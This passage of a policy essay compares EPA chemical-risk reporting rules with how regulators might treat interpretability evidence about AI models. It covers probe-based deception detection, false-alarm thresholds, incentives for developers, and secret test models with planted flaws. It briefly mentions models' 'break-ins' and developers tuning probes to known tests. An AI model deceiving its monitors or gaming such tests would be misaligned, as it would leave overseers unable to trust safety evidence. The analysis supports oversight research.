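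The consequences of reporting are also fairly mild. The EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* says that a notice doesn't necessarily lead to immediate regulation. Staff screen each one quickly and decide which chemicals need a closer look. The agency received 25,222 initial notices between 1977 and mid-December 2025, and now expects about 552 a year from 35 companies. It estimates that each notice takes about 50 hours and $5,000 to prepare. Many companies have told the agency that they responded to their own findings by warning workers, changing labels or production methods, or stopping production.

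A low standard of evidence for reporting and a higher one for restrictions would suit interpretability too. The regulator would hear about weak evidence early, and a report wouldn't automatically delay the developer's release. But the rule would need a sensible reporting threshold, since a probe with a 1% false alarm rate would otherwise produce about 10,000 notices from a million honest conversations. The EPA asks for reports of significant increases in tumours, and an AI regulator could similarly ask for reports of flag rates clearly above the rate on honest replies, or of any case in which researchers confirmed the deception.

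The chemical industry's record also shows that a legal duty may not be enough. By 1991, companies were complaining that high penalties for late reports discouraged them from searching old files. The EPA offered a one-time deal that let a company hand over overdue studies for $15,000 per study of effects in people and $6,000 per study of any other kind, up to $1 million in total. A company with only animal studies would reach the limit at its 167th and pay nothing for any more.

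Companies then produced 11,000 studies, which Wagner says was four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. This is the clearest evidence here that companies disclose more bad news when the penalties for doing so are lower. It doesn't isolate that effect, though, because the EPA also warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that stayed out. Some companies also claimed that the agency had changed its interpretation of the law, which the agency denied, so they may not have considered all these studies overdue.

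Section 8(e) doesn't require companies to test anything. The EPA notes that nearly all notices come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because larger ones can afford the toxicity tests. A company that does no research has nothing to report, so a reporting duty on its own could discourage research. Someone also has to read and share the notices. The EPA (2022) says it stopped publishing them in 2019 because it lacked resources and resumed only in January 2022, although its staff still had access to them.

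### Why developers pay for interpretability

AI developers' public statements give several reasons for funding interpretability besides getting reassuring results accepted. A higher standard could do serious damage if getting those results accepted were their main reason. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He hoped it would give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries like lending, where companies may have to explain their decisions by law and so find it hard to use a model that nobody understands. He also hoped it would help scientists learn from models trained on biological data.

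In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after finding that simple linear probes worked better on tasks such as detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Later that year, it described a more pragmatic approach, in which it would judge its methods by their progress on concrete safety problems and put less emphasis on fully reverse-engineering models. The team based these decisions on which tools worked, and could make them without knowing whether a regulator would accept a clean result.

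Developers' choices in 2026 also suggest that they value interpretability for their own use. Anthropic used its tools to investigate its models' break-ins, and Goodfire's work for OpenAI is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers.

Companies have an interest in giving admirable reasons for their spending, so their actions are better evidence of their motives than their statements. None of Anthropic's published risk ratings clearly depended on interpretability, yet the company kept paying for the research. That is hard to explain if the research has little value to the company apart from its effect on risk ratings. However, Anthropic may expect the evidence to count for more later, in which case an announcement that it never will might still reduce the research budget.

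A higher standard would probably affect some kinds of research more than others. A developer can debug a model or monitor it cheaply with a tool that finds only some of its problems. To support a claim that a problem is absent, the developer also has to measure how many problems the tool misses, using realistic flaws planted in many models. This work is slower and has fewer commercial uses. Kaur found that developers almost never report such measurements, which suggests they already neglect it. If reassuring results never counted, developers would have even less reason to do the work that could make those results trustworthy.

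### Keeping the incentive

One remedy is to give partial credit for partial evidence. Under the high bar in the screening example, only 20% of safe models pass, so nobody pays for a study. Suppose the regulator adds a lower level of acceptance, worth 15, that lets a developer release its model to a limited group of customers under close monitoring. If another 40% of safe models and 9% of dangerous ones reach only this level, the expected gains become:

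- Safe model: (20% × 40) + (40% × 15) − 10 = +4
- Dangerous model: (1% × 40) + (9% × 15) − 10 = −8.25

Developers of safe models now pay for the study, and the standard for full release is unchanged. But the limited release still has to be safe enough in its own right. A regulator that grants it only as a reward for research accepts a risk that the evidence doesn't justify. The regulator should also apply the discount for hidden tests at both levels, or developers could rerun cheap tests until they met the lower standard.

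Public or pooled funding would help with research that benefits everyone. Suppose a study of how often probes miss planted flaws costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five developers. No developer will pay for it alone, even though it is worth 20 to them together. If they share the cost, each pays 2 and gains 4. Wagner recommends that disinterested government or academic scientists do most of the basic research behind regulation, and suggests a fee or modest tax on companies to pay for part of it. In AI, such a fund could pay for work on open-weight models immediately, but work on commercial models would also require access to those models.

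Developers also need some protection when they disclose bad news in good faith. The 1991 programme is a useful precedent because companies knew the maximum penalty before they opened their files. But if regulators offered such deals regularly, companies would learn to wait for the next one. A better permanent rule would protect prompt disclosure, keep penalties for concealment, and leave the developer responsible for fixing the problem and for any harm the model had already caused.

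Publishing the standard in advance would help developers predict whether their evidence will be accepted. In Tetenov's model, proponents can decide sensibly whether to pay for a trial only because the regulator has already committed to a test. If the regulator can raise the standard after seeing a good result, developers will expect a lower chance of acceptance from the start.

California's Proposition 65 is some evidence that clear thresholds can encourage companies to cooperate. The law requires businesses to disclose chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects, unless they can show that exposure is below a defined level of risk. Companies therefore wanted the state to set those levels. Wagner reports that the state published standards for 282 chemicals in less than five years, with close cooperation from the companies.

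Interpretability is harder to standardise. Amodei argued in 2025 that it was too early for a law to make developers examine their models' internals, because it was unclear what it should require. A regulator could begin with narrower requirements, such as a minimum hit rate on planted flaws, a maximum false alarm rate and a complete record of tests. It should keep the test models secret, since a developer that knew them could tune its probe to their planted flaws and still miss others.
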